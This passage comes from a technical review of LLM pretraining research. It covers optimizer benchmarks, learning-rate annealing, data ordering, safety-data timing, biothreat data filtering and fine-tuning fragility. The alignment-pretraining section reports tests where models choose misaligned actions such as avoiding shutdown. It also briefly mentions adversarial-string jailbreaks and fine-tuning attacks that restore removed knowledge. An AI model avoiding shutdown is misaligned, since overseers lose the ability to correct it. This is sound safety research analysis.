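*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* appeared at about the same time as the study by Wen and colleagues and also compared the final losses of tuned runs. It drew on 2,900 trained models but ranked the optimizers differently.

*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* puts AdEMAMix and MARS well ahead of all the other optimizers, including Muon, at 720 million parameters. AdEMAMix adds a second, much slower running average of past gradients to AdamW, and MARS uses the change in the gradient since the previous step to reduce noise. Soap beat AdamW at data ratios up to about 1×, but AdamW overtook it in the longest runs, at about 3.4×. By contrast, Wen and colleagues had found that Soap's advantage grew as training got longer.

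Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mostly to batch size. They used batches of at least 0.4 million tokens, whereas the most thoroughly tuned runs in the other benchmark used 0.02 or 0.1 million. Small batches are noisier, which should favour methods that reduce noise, such as AdEMAMix and MARS. But MARS did poorly with the smallest batches and rose to second place with larger ones.

Their other explanation, the learning rate, is more convincing. Wen and colleagues found that the best learning rates for 520-million-parameter models were usually 0.004 to 0.008. The other team used 0.001 to 0.002 for its larger models and carried some settings over from smaller ones. It also tuned mostly at short training lengths and reused the settings for longer runs. When it retuned a 124-million-parameter model for a long run, Soap and Muon worked better with higher learning rates and closed some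 of the gap to AdEMAMix.

Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix, so its lead still needs an independent check. One of its inventors, Matteo Pagliardini, is also an author of the benchmark that ranks it first. According to *Survey of Optimizers* (Xu, 2026), the original AdEMAMix paper reports that a 1.3-billion-parameter model matched AdamW with 101 billion tokens instead of 197 billion, a 1.95× speedup. Xu advises against expecting the same speedup elsewhere.

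The benchmark also includes a ranking that incomplete annealing may have helped decide. Soap's inventors lowered the learning rate to 10% of its peak, used very little weight decay, and added an extra term to the loss. In a similar setup, Soap beats AdamW at 1×. When the benchmark team lowered the rate to 1%, raised the weight decay to 0.1, and dropped the extra term, AdamW won. Because the team changed all three settings, nobody knows how much the annealing mattered.

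### Does Muon's advantage shrink as models grow?

Wen and colleagues concluded that matrix-based optimizers lose most of their advantage by 1.2 billion parameters. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, argue that this loss is another tuning problem. They tuned Muon, Soap and a related optimizer, Shampoo, on a 190-million-parameter model, then used scaling rules to adjust the settings for larger models. All three kept a speedup of about 1.4× over a tuned AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the team left the settings unchanged as the models grew, the speedup soon disappeared.

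Qiu and colleagues' explanation involves weight decay, which multiplies the weights by 1 − r·λ at each step, where r is the learning rate and λ is the weight-decay setting. They found that the best r·λ is roughly proportional to 1/width, where width is the size of the network's internal state. AdamW's best learning rate also falls as 1/width, so the same λ works at every size. But for most of Muon's weights, the best learning rate hardly changes with width, so λ has to fall instead. If researchers leave λ unchanged, Muon gets too much weight decay in large models. Using AdamW's rules for both r and λ cut Muon's speedup at 1.4 billion parameters to below 1.1×.

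This could explain much of the decline Wen and colleagues saw. They used λ = 0.1 for Muon at both 130 million and 1.2 billion parameters, because their tests on small models had suggested that one value was good enough, meaning that its loss was at most 0.0064 above the best. In the 1.2-billion-parameter runs at 8×, a loss 0.0064 lower would have raised Muon's speedup from 1.09× to 1.29×. At 1×, the ratio Qiu and colleagues used, the speedup would have risen from 1.18× to 1.26×, so this can't account for the whole difference between the studies. The two studies also used different batch sizes and training data.

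A follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), also points to weight decay. It proposes Hyperball, which replaces weight decay by holding the overall size of each weight matrix constant, so that the learning rate directly controls how fast the weights change direction. At 1.2 billion parameters, ordinary Muon was again only about 10% faster than AdamW, but with Hyperball the speedup was 20–30% and grew with training length. Runs with Hyperball started slightly behind those with weight decay and overtook them as the learning rate fell, so a comparison before annealing could have led researchers to reject Hyperball.

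Results from much larger models also suggest that Muon keeps its advantage over AdamW. Wen and colleagues had extrapolated from their 2025 results that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 1×. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Muon did better in far larger models trained at NVIDIA. One had 30 billion parameters, with 3 billion active for each token, and trained on 3 trillion tokens. At equal batch sizes, Muon had the lower training loss and scored 82.5 on mathematics against AdamW's 79.7, while the two tied on coding. Another model had 72 billion parameters, with 8 billion active for each token. Muon finished with a lower loss than AdamW even though its batches were twice as large, which normally makes training on a fixed number of tokens less efficient.

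All of these models used warmup-stable-decay and annealed to 1% of the peak learning rate, so schedule state is not a concern. Tuning is a concern, because the NVIDIA team did not search for each optimizer's best learning rate at full size. It chose Muon's learning rate by matching the typical size of Muon's updates to AdamW's, a rule that Qiu and colleagues consider incorrect. The paper also gives no speedup factor. It is good evidence that Muon can beat AdamW in large models, especially with large batches, but not that Muon is 1.4 times as fast.

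Soap needed changes before it worked at this scale. The standard version recalculates its rotation only every few steps and leaves out the latest gradient. With large batches, this caused loss spikes in a 621-million-parameter model and made an 8-billion-parameter model diverge, a failure that small-scale tests could not have revealed. Khona and colleagues fixed this by updating the rotation at every step with the current gradient. With a further change to how it estimates correlations, Soap slightly outperformed Muon.

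Developers have started using Muon for their largest models, including DeepSeek-V4. None of the tuned comparisons above showed Muon to be twice as efficient as AdamW, though *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) still repeats that claim.

### Fewer tokens, but how many hours?

Most of these speedups are measured in training tokens, but matrix-based optimizers also take longer per step. Wen and colleagues note that a good implementation can keep the extra time below 10%. If each step takes 10% longer, a 1.09× speedup in tokens saves no time, while a 1.4× speedup falls to 1.27×.

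Poor implementations cost much more. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon and AdamW on two small language models and two image classifiers. The standard implementation of Muon's update took up over half of the training time. By the clock, AdamW came out ahead on language and Muon on images. Muon also depended more on tuning. With a randomly chosen configuration, it fell an average of 13.7% short of the best result, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. (That score covers the whole validation curve instead of just the endpoint, so it also rewards fast early progress.)

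Muon's extra time per step can matter in larger models too. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on networks of 1.3 to 15 billion parameters that learn to generate data by removing noise. Muon had the lower loss at equal steps, but AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time. However, those losses come from partway through the runs. To find out which optimizer is better for a given number of hours, researchers would have to set both schedules to end after that many hours, following the rule from *No Train No Gain*.

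### Claimed and re-tested speedups

The table compares the original claims with results from the end of training. Speedups are relative to AdamW unless stated otherwise, and all the runs are tuned except those at 30 and 72 billion parameters.

| Method | Claimed speedup | Speedup at the end of training | Scale tested | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer stacking | Faster training | Over 2× at 6 hours, none at 24 | T5-Base | Kaddour and colleagues |
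| Sophia | 2× | None significant | Below 0.5B | Wen and colleagues (2025) |
| MARS, Cautious AdamW | 2× | Below 1.2× on average | 130M–520M | Wen and colleagues (2025) |
| AdEMAMix | 1.95× | Ahead of AdamW, no factor given | 720M | *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* |
| Soap | 1.4× | 1.2–1.3×, falling to about 1.1× | 300M–1.2B | Wen and colleagues (2025) |
| Soap | 1.4× | About 1.4× | 190M–1.4B | Qiu and colleagues |
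| Muon | 1.3–2× | About 1.3×, falling to 1.1× | 130M–1.2B | Wen and colleagues (2025) |
| Muon | 1.3–2× | About 1.4× | 190M–1.4B | Qiu and colleagues |
| Muon | 1.3–2× | Ahead of AdamW, no factor given | 30B and 72B | Khona and colleagues |
| Muon with Hyperball | 1.2–1.3× | 1.2–1.3×, from its inventors only | 1.2B | Wen and colleagues (2026) |
| Muon with scaled weight decay | 1.52× over ordinary Muon, at shared settings | 1.03× over ordinary Muon | 1.9M active | Xin |

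## Pretraining data, including data chosen for safety

Researchers who compare two optimizers can train both arms on the same text in the same order and anneal both. If the arms differ in their data, annealing both is not enough to make the comparison fair. Suppose one team mixes safety text into the first half of a run and another adds it during annealing. Both runs end at a learning rate of zero, but the first model trained on the safety text at a high learning rate and then on other text for half the run, while the second trained on it at a low learning rate just before the end. The runs therefore differ in both when the model saw the safety text and the learning rate at that point, and in published studies the amount of safety text usually differs too.

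### What a batch leaves behind

The bowl model shows how these factors combine. Suppose each batch of text pulls the weight x towards its own target m, so that its loss is h·(x − m)²/2. One training step then gives

x_new = (1 − r·h)·x + r·h·m

Each step mixes a share r·h of the new target into the weight and shrinks everything already there by the same share. When r·h is small, the last n batches account for about

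1 − e^(−h·S)

of the final weight, where S is the sum of the learning rates over those n steps.

Let h = 0.01 and the peak learning rate be 0.1. At a constant rate, the last 200 batches determine 18% of the final weight. If the learning rate instead anneals linearly to zero over the last 2,000 steps, they determine only 1%, and the most influential batch comes about 1,400 steps before the end. The most influential batch comes later in steeper directions and earlier in flatter ones, so the same point in training may be too late for text to teach the model one thing but a good time to teach it another.

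Real models behave similarly. Bergsma and colleagues measured finished models' loss on their training batches in the original order. Models trained with a constant learning rate, or with decay to 10% of the peak, fitted the last batches far too closely. Models trained with decay to zero had their best fit on batches slightly before the end. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) tests whether this measurement shows where to put good data. The researchers retrained a model several times, each time with the same high-quality text in a different tenth of the run. The best place was where the finished model had fitted its training batches best, which can be well before the end when the learning rate falls in sudden steps.

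### When the schedule decides which data order wins

Developers have tried sorting their training text so that the best comes last, usually with disappointing results. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) attribute this to annealing in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens of web text, either shuffled or sorted by an automatic quality score. At a constant learning rate, sorting gave a clearly lower validation loss. Annealing to near zero removed most of that advantage, and longer or deeper annealing removed more of it. A team that compared the two orders before annealing would have picked sorting and then gained almost nothing from it.

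The advantage returned when they kept the rate constant and averaged the last six checkpoints. These are average scores on eight benchmarks:

| How the run ended | Shuffled | Sorted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine decay | 49.13 | 49.73 | +0.60 |
| Warmup-stable-decay | 50.56 | 50.34 | −0.22 |
| Constant rate, averaged checkpoints | 49.94 | 50.95 | +1.01 |

Luo and colleagues attribute this to the best text arriving when the steps are too small to make use of it. The cosine row doesn't fit this explanation very well, because sorting helped more with cosine than with warmup-stable-decay, even though cosine leaves a lower learning rate for the final text. This suggests that differences of half a point are partly noise. The validation loss is also somewhat biased towards sorting, because the validation set consisted of the highest-scoring documents, which most resemble the text at the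 end of a sorted run.

Their best recipe combined sorted text and averaged checkpoints with a learning rate that fell only to about a third of its peak. Linear decay to zero, the default suggested earlier, therefore disadvantages an arm whose best data comes last.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports an outright reversal. Its main experiments start from a 630-million-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens of web text. The researchers then trained it on 21 billion more, a fixed share of which was mathematics. They could save all the mathematics for a pure final stage or start earlier and dilute it with web text. If mathematics makes up a share α of these tokens and a share γ of the final mixture, that mixture has to begin at

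start = T·(1 − α/γ)

where T is the length of the continued training. With α at 10%, pure mathematics fills the last tenth of the steps, and a half-and-half mixture fills the last fifth.

The diluted mixture gave the lower final loss on mathematics when the learning rate fell throughout the continued training, but the pure final stage gave the lower loss when the rate was constant. Every run used the same amount of mathematics and the same total amount of training. The reversal also appeared in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

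Summing the learning rates explains most of this. If the rate falls linearly to zero, mathematics that fills the last tenth of the steps gets only 1% of the summed learning rate. If the same mathematics is instead half of the data in the last fifth of the steps, it gets half of that period's 4%, or 2%. In general, if mathematics is a fraction α of all the training data and a fraction γ of the final mixture, its share is α²/γ. At a constant rate its share is α however the researchers arrange the data, and later text has an advantage because the model has less time to forget it.

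The schedules that achieved the lowest loss on mathematics kept the learning rate high after the mathematics data arrived and annealed only near the end. In all 19 sweeps, the best annealing phase took between 10% and 40% of the time from the arrival of that data to the end of the run. This beat both a constant rate and annealing as soon as the data arrived. The loss on web text rose as the mathematics data became more concentrated, whether the rate was constant or falling.

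### Short annealing runs as a test of data

Developers also use annealing to evaluate data sources. They take one checkpoint from a trunk, anneal one branch on the usual text and another on a mixture that includes the new source, and compare the endpoints. Both branches finish annealed, so their schedule states match. Testing ten sources and a control takes 220 billion tokens if each branch lasts 20 billion, whereas ten full pretraining runs would take trillions.

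The weakness is that the ranking may depend on the length of the branch. In the bowl model, the excess loss in a direction of curvature h shrinks in proportion to e^(−2·h·S). Suppose source A can lower the loss by at most 0.03, in a steep direction with h = 0.1, and source B by at most 0.10, in a gentle one with h = 0.005. With linear annealing from a rate of 0.1 and no noise, the improvements are

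| Invented example | 200 annealing steps | 2,000 annealing steps |
|---|---|---|
| Source A | **0.026** | 0.030 |
| Source B | 0.010 | **0.063** |

Anyone planning a long annealing phase who relies on the short test will choose the wrong source. Running the test at two lengths, one several times as long as the other, would reveal the problem.

The effect of adding curated data also depends on the learning-rate schedule. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes raising the share of curated text in the last 10% of a small language model's training under two schedules. With warmup-stable-decay, this gave the best score of the four configurations tested, but with cosine, the score was slightly worse than without the curated text. The report suggests that the model may need time to adapt to new text, and that the learning rate at the end of a cosine schedule may be too low for this. This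 fits the learning rates involved, since both schedules ended at a tenth of the peak. Cosine therefore averaged about 11% of the peak over the last 10% of training, while a linear decay from the peak would have averaged 55%.

An annealing test that uses the planned schedule is therefore a good way to choose text for the annealing phase. It is weaker evidence about which text to use in the trunk, where training updates are larger and the model has more time to forget what it learned.

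### Starting safety data at different times

Most safety training happens after pretraining, and further training can often undo it. Several teams have therefore put safety data into pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the safety data at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Before then, each model trained only on text that a filter had rated safe.

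The safety data consisted of harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, and harmful requests paired with refusals. In one version of the experiment, the team also inserted a special marker at random places in harmful text. A search procedure called SafeBeam can then drop any partial answer if the model predicts that the marker comes next.

The best start time depended on how the model generated its answers:

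- **Ordinary sampling.** The models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, both straight after pretraining and after instruction tuning. After a further round of training on harmless mathematics problems, a start at 20% did best. The model that never received safety data was the least safe after pretraining.
- **SafeBeam.** Starting at the beginning was best at all three stages. The exception was an attack that searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply, against which starting at 20% or 60% was much more robust.

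It is hard to tell what caused these differences, because start time determines several other things. An earlier start means more safety data, and it also means a different share of the summed learning rate. That share depends on the schedule, and Sam and colleagues say only that they used the one from SmolLM2, an open language model, without specifying when their own runs annealed. The table shows how much this could matter, ignoring warmup:

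| Safety data begins | Tokens left | Learning rate left: constant, then linear decay over last 10% | Learning rate left: cosine to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 600 billion | 100% | 100% |
| After 20% | 480 billion | 79% | 61% |
| After 60% | 240 billion | 37% | 10% |

Starting at 60% could therefore be a substantial intervention or a fairly light one. The four arms share a schedule, so their schedule states match. But if the runs never annealed, all four scores after pretraining come from unannealed checkpoints, and the ranking needs to be checked with the test described earlier.

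Sam and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of data varies, but argue that timing must matter too because safety didn't rise steadily with the amount. That result rules out the simplest alternative, that more safety data is always better. However, an ideal amount somewhere in the middle would produce the same pattern even if timing had no effect.

The start time of the safety data also affects accuracy on trivia questions. Accuracy was 12.7% with safety data from the start of training, 10.0% from 20% of the way through, 5.8% from 60%, and 6.0% without it. Sam and colleagues suggest that the rewritten text is simply good training data. If so, the models differ in general ability as well as in safety training.

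Every model in the study that received safety data kept receiving it until the end, so the study tests how early to begin but not whether early data has a lasting effect once it stops. The error bars for ordinary sampling come from sampling the same models repeatedly, so they don't show how much a second pretraining run would differ. The evidence that some safety data beats none is fairly good, since the result holds across several start times, but the evidence for waiting until 20% or 60% is much weaker.

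### Filtering before and during annealing

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge of biological weapons out of models by removing related documents from the pretraining data. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without those documents, then tested them on biology questions used as a proxy for the dangerous knowledge.

For every model, the learning rate followed a cosine from 0.0003 down to 0.000012 over 500 billion tokens, then rose again and fell to zero over another 50 billion. The mixture in this second stage had more scientific papers and instructions. The team replaced the documents it removed, so all models trained on the same number of tokens. Because every final model was annealed, this is one of the cleaner safety comparisons in how it handles schedules.

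The strict filter rejected every document containing at least two terms from a list of about 6,000. The lenient filter passed those documents to a small classifier and rejected only the ones it flagged. Both test formats have four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%. The first format shows the model all four answers together. The second scores each answer separately, which makes it harder for the model to exploit clues in the wording.

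| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | Biology, answers shown | Biology, answers scored separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict | Strict | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict | Lenient | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Lenient | Lenient | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Lenient | Strict | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

All four filtered models averaged 9 to 10 points below the unfiltered one on biology, with no consistent loss of general knowledge. They came from two filtered pretraining runs, each annealed once with each of the two filters. The drop was about the same in both runs, so luck is a less likely explanation. The differences between the filters are too small to interpret. On one general test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, the filtered models scored between 47% and 54%, so single runs vary by several points.

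The effect of filtering also persisted through further training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on biothreat-related papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, to see whether the knowledge would return. The filtered models resisted this much better than an unfiltered model protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. Filtering did not help when the prompt contained the information, and no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with such a prompt.

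The study doesn't show which phase of filtering was responsible for the result, because no model was filtered in only one phase. The team chose an annealing mixture rich in science partly to give the unfiltered model a high score on the biology test, so much of that model's knowledge could come from the last 50 billion tokens. If so, developers might need to filter only a tenth as much text. But if they filtered only those tokens, knowledge from pretraining might survive in a form that the test misses and fine-tuning quickly restores.

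Two more annealing runs would do much to settle this. One would anneal the filtered pretraining checkpoint on unfiltered text, and the other the unfiltered checkpoint on filtered text. O'Brien and colleagues have released both checkpoints, so the two runs together would take 100 billion tokens, less than a fifth of the number needed to train one model from scratch. Both new models should go through the same fine-tuning attack.

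The team tested one intervention only during annealing, adding documents with false information about biological threats to the data mixture for filtered models. This brought no convincing benefit and often raised the models' biology scores. The result may not apply to false documents spread throughout pretraining.

*Deep Ignorance* seems to conflict with the study by Sam and colleagues, where the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a plausible way to reconcile such results. Precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, so removing them keeps a model from learning it. A tendency to comply with harmful requests needs no special knowledge, and a model may need to have seen harmful material to recognise and refuse it.

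### Adding alignment data early or late

The most informative study of timing so far is by Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*. They reused the unfiltered pretraining checkpoint from *Deep Ignorance* and trained further models of the same size, adding synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations. The documents entered at one of three stages:

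- throughout the 500 billion tokens of pretraining and the 50 billion of midtraining, a phase in which the team raised the learning rate again and annealed it to zero on better data
- during midtraining only
- in an extra stage of 1 billion tokens after midtraining, half of them synthetic and half repeated from midtraining.

Each test question described a short scenario with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. These percentages show how often models chose the misaligned action on the questions the team had used to generate the documents. Post-training here means fine-tuning on conversations, then training on pairs of better and worse answers.

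| Alignment documents | Synthetic tokens | Before post-training | After post-training | After, with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | **13.2%** | **9.3%** |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Extra final stage | 0.5 billion | **0.9%** | 15.2% | 9.4% |

Before post-training, adding the documents later worked better, and adding them in the extra final stage almost eliminated misaligned choices. After post-training, adding them throughout training worked about as well as adding them at the very end, and adding them only in midtraining worked worst. The pattern was the same on questions without matching documents. The team had annealed all of these models before post-training, so a lack of annealing doesn't explain why the ranking changed. Later training can change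 the ranking even of annealed models.

The cleanest contrast in the table is between the model with documents throughout and the model with documents in midtraining only. Both had the same midtraining mixture, so they differ mainly in the 5 billion synthetic tokens from pretraining. Those tokens had no visible benefit before post-training (9.2% against 6.0%), but afterwards the model trained on them made far fewer misaligned choices. Early alignment data may therefore have an effect that appears only after post-training. However, this evidence comes from one pretraining run per arm, and the two models were also trained on their ordinary text in a different order.

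The extra final stage seems to be an intervention with its own annealing. It raised the learning rate to 0.000225 and lowered it to zero again, and no control model went through the same stage on neutral text. However, Tice and colleagues also trained a model on the same schedule with documents about misbehaving AI in the final stage. That model chose the misaligned action 73.5% of the time, so the content of the documents must account for most of the effect.

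That stage and the midtraining-only arm are also better matched than they first appear. Both used about 0.5 billion synthetic tokens and cosine learning-rate schedules that fell from the same peak to zero, so their average learning rates were roughly equal. They differed in the concentration of the synthetic documents (50% versus 1%) and in how much other text came after them.

When the documents about misbehaving AI were included throughout training, the model was worse than the unmodified one before post-training (50.8%) but better afterwards (26.9% against 34.9%). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure makes bad behaviour easier to train away, as some earlier work on toxic text had found. With only one run per arm, the result could also be due to chance.

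Checkpoints from midtraining provide rare evidence on how annealing affects a safety score. The share of misaligned choices mostly reached its final level early in midtraining, while the learning rate was still high, so an unannealed checkpoint would often have given about the same score on this test as the final one. The first 2,000 steps are harder to interpret because the learning rate rose from almost fully annealed to near its peak while the text mixture and context length also changed. The model trained with misalignment documents throughout improved sharply over those steps, and Tice and colleagues could not explain why.

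### An experiment that would separate the causes

In an ordinary schedule, the time at which a model reads some text also determines the learning rate. A constant-rate trunk breaks this link. Suppose each run lasts 100 billion tokens, with a constant rate for the first 80 billion and linear annealing to zero over the last 20 billion. Seven arms would then be enough:

| Arm | Safety text | When (billions of tokens) | Learning rate at that time | New training needed |
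|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | | | 100 billion |
| Early | 2 billion | 20–40 | Peak | 80 billion |
| Late | 2 billion | 60–80 | Peak | 40 billion |
| Late, double amount | 4 billion | 60–80 | Peak | 40 billion |
| Late, half rate | 2 billion | 60–80 | Half the peak | 40 billion |
| Half rate only | None | 60–80 | Half the peak | 40 billion |
| Annealing | 2 billion | 80–100 | Falling, half the peak on average | 20 billion |

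In the two half-rate arms, the learning rate returns to its peak at 80 billion tokens, so all seven arms anneal in the same way. Branching the arms from the baseline wherever possible reduces the total training from 700 billion tokens to 360 billion.

Comparing "late" with "early" measures the effect of timing, with the amount and learning rate held fixed, and comparing "late, double amount" with "late" measures the effect of amount. For the learning rate, researchers would subtract "half rate only" from "late, half rate", subtract the baseline from "late", and compare the two differences. The annealing arm has the same amount of safety text and the same average rate as "late, half rate", but no other training follows the safety text, so comparing these two arms shows how much of the effect later training erases.

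The safety text should replace ordinary text, so that training is the same length in every arm. If the safety text is synthetic, the other arms need the same amount of synthetic text on unrelated subjects, because the trivia scores in Sam and colleagues' study suggest that rewritten text can help by itself.

The researchers should score every arm three times: at 80 billion tokens, after annealing, and after identical post-training. The first two scores would show whether annealing changes the ranking, and the third would show whether the early arm has a delayed benefit like the one in *Alignment Pretraining*. They would also need to repeat the whole set from at least two more random starting points, because chance variation in a shared trunk affects every arm that branches from it.

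## Fine-tuning from annealed and unannealed checkpoints

Before releasing a model, developers usually put it through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example prompts and answers, and they often compress it too. An annealed checkpoint starts these stages with a lower loss than an unannealed one. But annealing also makes a model more sensitive to changes in its weights, so these stages can degrade it more, sometimes enough that the unannealed checkpoint ends up performing better.

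### Catastrophic overtraining

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, report that extra pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an openly developed model, on a set of assistant conversations. The base model kept improving as it trained on more text, but after fine-tuning, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens did about 3% worse on a test of instruction-following and 2% worse on science questions than the checkpoint from 2.3 trillion. It was no better than one from 1.5 trillion. The team chose the best fine-tuning learning rate for each checkpoint and averaged three runs, so neither a bad learning rate nor a single unlucky run explains the drop. They call the effect catastrophic overtraining. It did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion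 tokens, which is far less text per parameter than the smaller model received.

All the OLMo-1B checkpoints came from one pretraining run with a falling learning rate, so the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens had seen more text and was further through its annealing than earlier ones. Springer and colleagues point out this problem, and they trained a second set of models to avoid it. These models had 15 to 90 million parameters and were trained on 4 to 128 billion tokens, each with its own cosine schedule that brought the learning rate to zero by the end.

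The effect remained in the 30-million-parameter models. When the team added random noise of a fixed size to the models' weights, the longest-trained models degraded most. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern, and beyond a certain length of pretraining, the added damage from fine-tuning outweighed the gains from more pretraining. Choosing the best learning rate for each model did not always help. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, code and two classification tasks, models pretrained for very long were still worse at predicting ordinary web text than models pretrained for less time.

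### Sharpness

Sharpness is how steeply the loss rises when the weights change slightly. In the bowl model it is the curvature h. A real network has a different curvature in each direction, and researchers usually report either the largest curvature or the sum over all directions. If fine-tuning moves the weights a distance d in a direction with curvature k, the loss on pretraining text rises by about

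forgetting = k·d²/2

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this formula on 60-million-parameter models fine-tuned on code. The formula usually overestimated the damage, so it is best read as a rough upper limit.

The formula shows when an unannealed checkpoint can win. Let G be the annealing gain, and suppose annealing raises the curvature from k₀ to k₁. If fine-tuning moves both checkpoints equally far, the annealed one stays ahead only if

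G > (k₁ − k₀)·d²/2

Suppose annealing lowers the loss by 0.10 and raises the curvature from 1 to 3. Light fine-tuning with d = 0.1 adds 0.005 to the unannealed model's loss and 0.015 to the annealed model's, so the annealed model's loss is still 0.09 lower. Heavy fine-tuning with d = 0.5 adds 0.125 to the unannealed model's loss and 0.375 to the annealed model's, so the unannealed model's loss ends up 0.15 lower.

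The bowl model also suggests why annealing might increase sharpness. Training is stable only while r·h is below 2, so at learning rate r the weights can't settle anywhere with a curvature above 2/r. Lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 raises that limit from 20 to 200. With plain gradient descent, sharpness tends to climb to the limit and stay near it. It is less certain that language models trained with AdamW behave the same way, because they train on random batches and AdamW rescales its steps.

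Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, measured sharpness in the pretraining checkpoints of five language models. Calculating curvature directly is too expensive at this size, so they added a little noise to the weights and measured how much the predictions changed:

estimated sharpness = average of KL(p_noisy, p_original)

Here p_original is the model's probability distribution over the next token, and p_noisy is the distribution after adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to each weight. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are. The average covers about 4,000 text samples, with ten draws of noise per batch. In a 14-million-parameter model, where the team could also calculate the largest curvature, the two measures rose and fell together.

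Two of the five models, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion), used a warmup-stable-decay learning rate schedule. In both, sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the learning rate fell. Rofin and colleagues then fine-tuned successive checkpoints for 500 steps at fixed learning rates and measured the drop in accuracy on six general benchmarks. At high fine-tuning learning rates, SmolLM3's drop in accuracy suddenly grew larger at the point where annealing had begun. From that point, fine-tuning also changed the model's internal representations more.

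The fine-tuning rate itself had a similar effect. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion parameters at several rates and compared them at equal training loss. The models with higher rates had lost more general ability. In the bowl model, a step from a point with gradient g moves the weight by r·g and lowers the loss by r·g²·(1 − r·h/2), so

distance moved per unit of loss = 1/(g·(1 − r·h/2))

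Raising r·h, the learning rate times the sharpness, from 0.2 to 1 makes the weights move 80% further for the same improvement. Only the product matters, so doubling the sharpness has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. Much the same happened in OLMo, where starting from a later, sharper checkpoint changed each training step in the same way as a higher fine-tuning learning rate.

### Does annealing cause the sharpness?

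Rofin and colleagues write that they "technically cannot claim causality", and their one direct test did not support a causal link. They continued SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps from a checkpoint trained at a constant learning rate, once at the same rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the last 1,000 steps. Sharpness was about the same in both runs and, if anything, fell slightly. They suspect that the test was too short or that a change of training text disturbed it. The first explanation is plausible, since the test annealed the model over about 2 billion tokens, while the original annealing used roughly 1 trillion.

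Two other teams have better evidence on whether annealing increases sharpness. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate and annealed branches from several points in that run. Sharpness surged whenever the rate fell. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pretrained 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in their schedules, and the annealed models finished two to three times as sharp as the one trained at a constant rate. Both teams set the schedules themselves, so annealing very probably causes the rise.

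This could account for much of the overtraining in OLMo-1B, whose learning rate fell as its token count grew. SmolLM3 trained at a constant rate for about 10 trillion tokens, more than 3,000 per parameter, and its sharpness changed little. Training on a large amount of text therefore does not, by itself, seem to make a model fragile.

The small models that Springer and colleagues annealed separately are harder to explain, because their learning rates all ended at zero. One possibility is that the models trained for longer also annealed for longer. On a cosine schedule with the same peak rate and batch size, a run of 128 billion tokens spends 32 times as many steps below any given learning rate as a run of 4 billion. None of these studies separated training length from annealing length. Doing so would require branching from several points on one trunk, annealing each branch for the same number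 of steps, and fine-tuning them all.

### Pretraining without annealing

Yano and colleagues studied whether to anneal at all. They pretrained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with a constant learning rate after warmup, and compared them with models that used warmup-stable-decay, linear or cosine schedules ending at zero or a tenth of the peak. In some experiments they added midtraining on higher-quality text. They tried a wide range of fine-tuning learning rates for every base model and kept the best.

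The table shows the result for the model that was never annealed minus the best result among the annealed models. A positive difference means the model that was never annealed did worse on loss or better on benchmark scores, which are in points.

| Model and training | Loss before fine-tuning | Benchmarks before fine-tuning | Benchmarks after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, pretraining only | +0.071 | −1.7 | **+0.3** |
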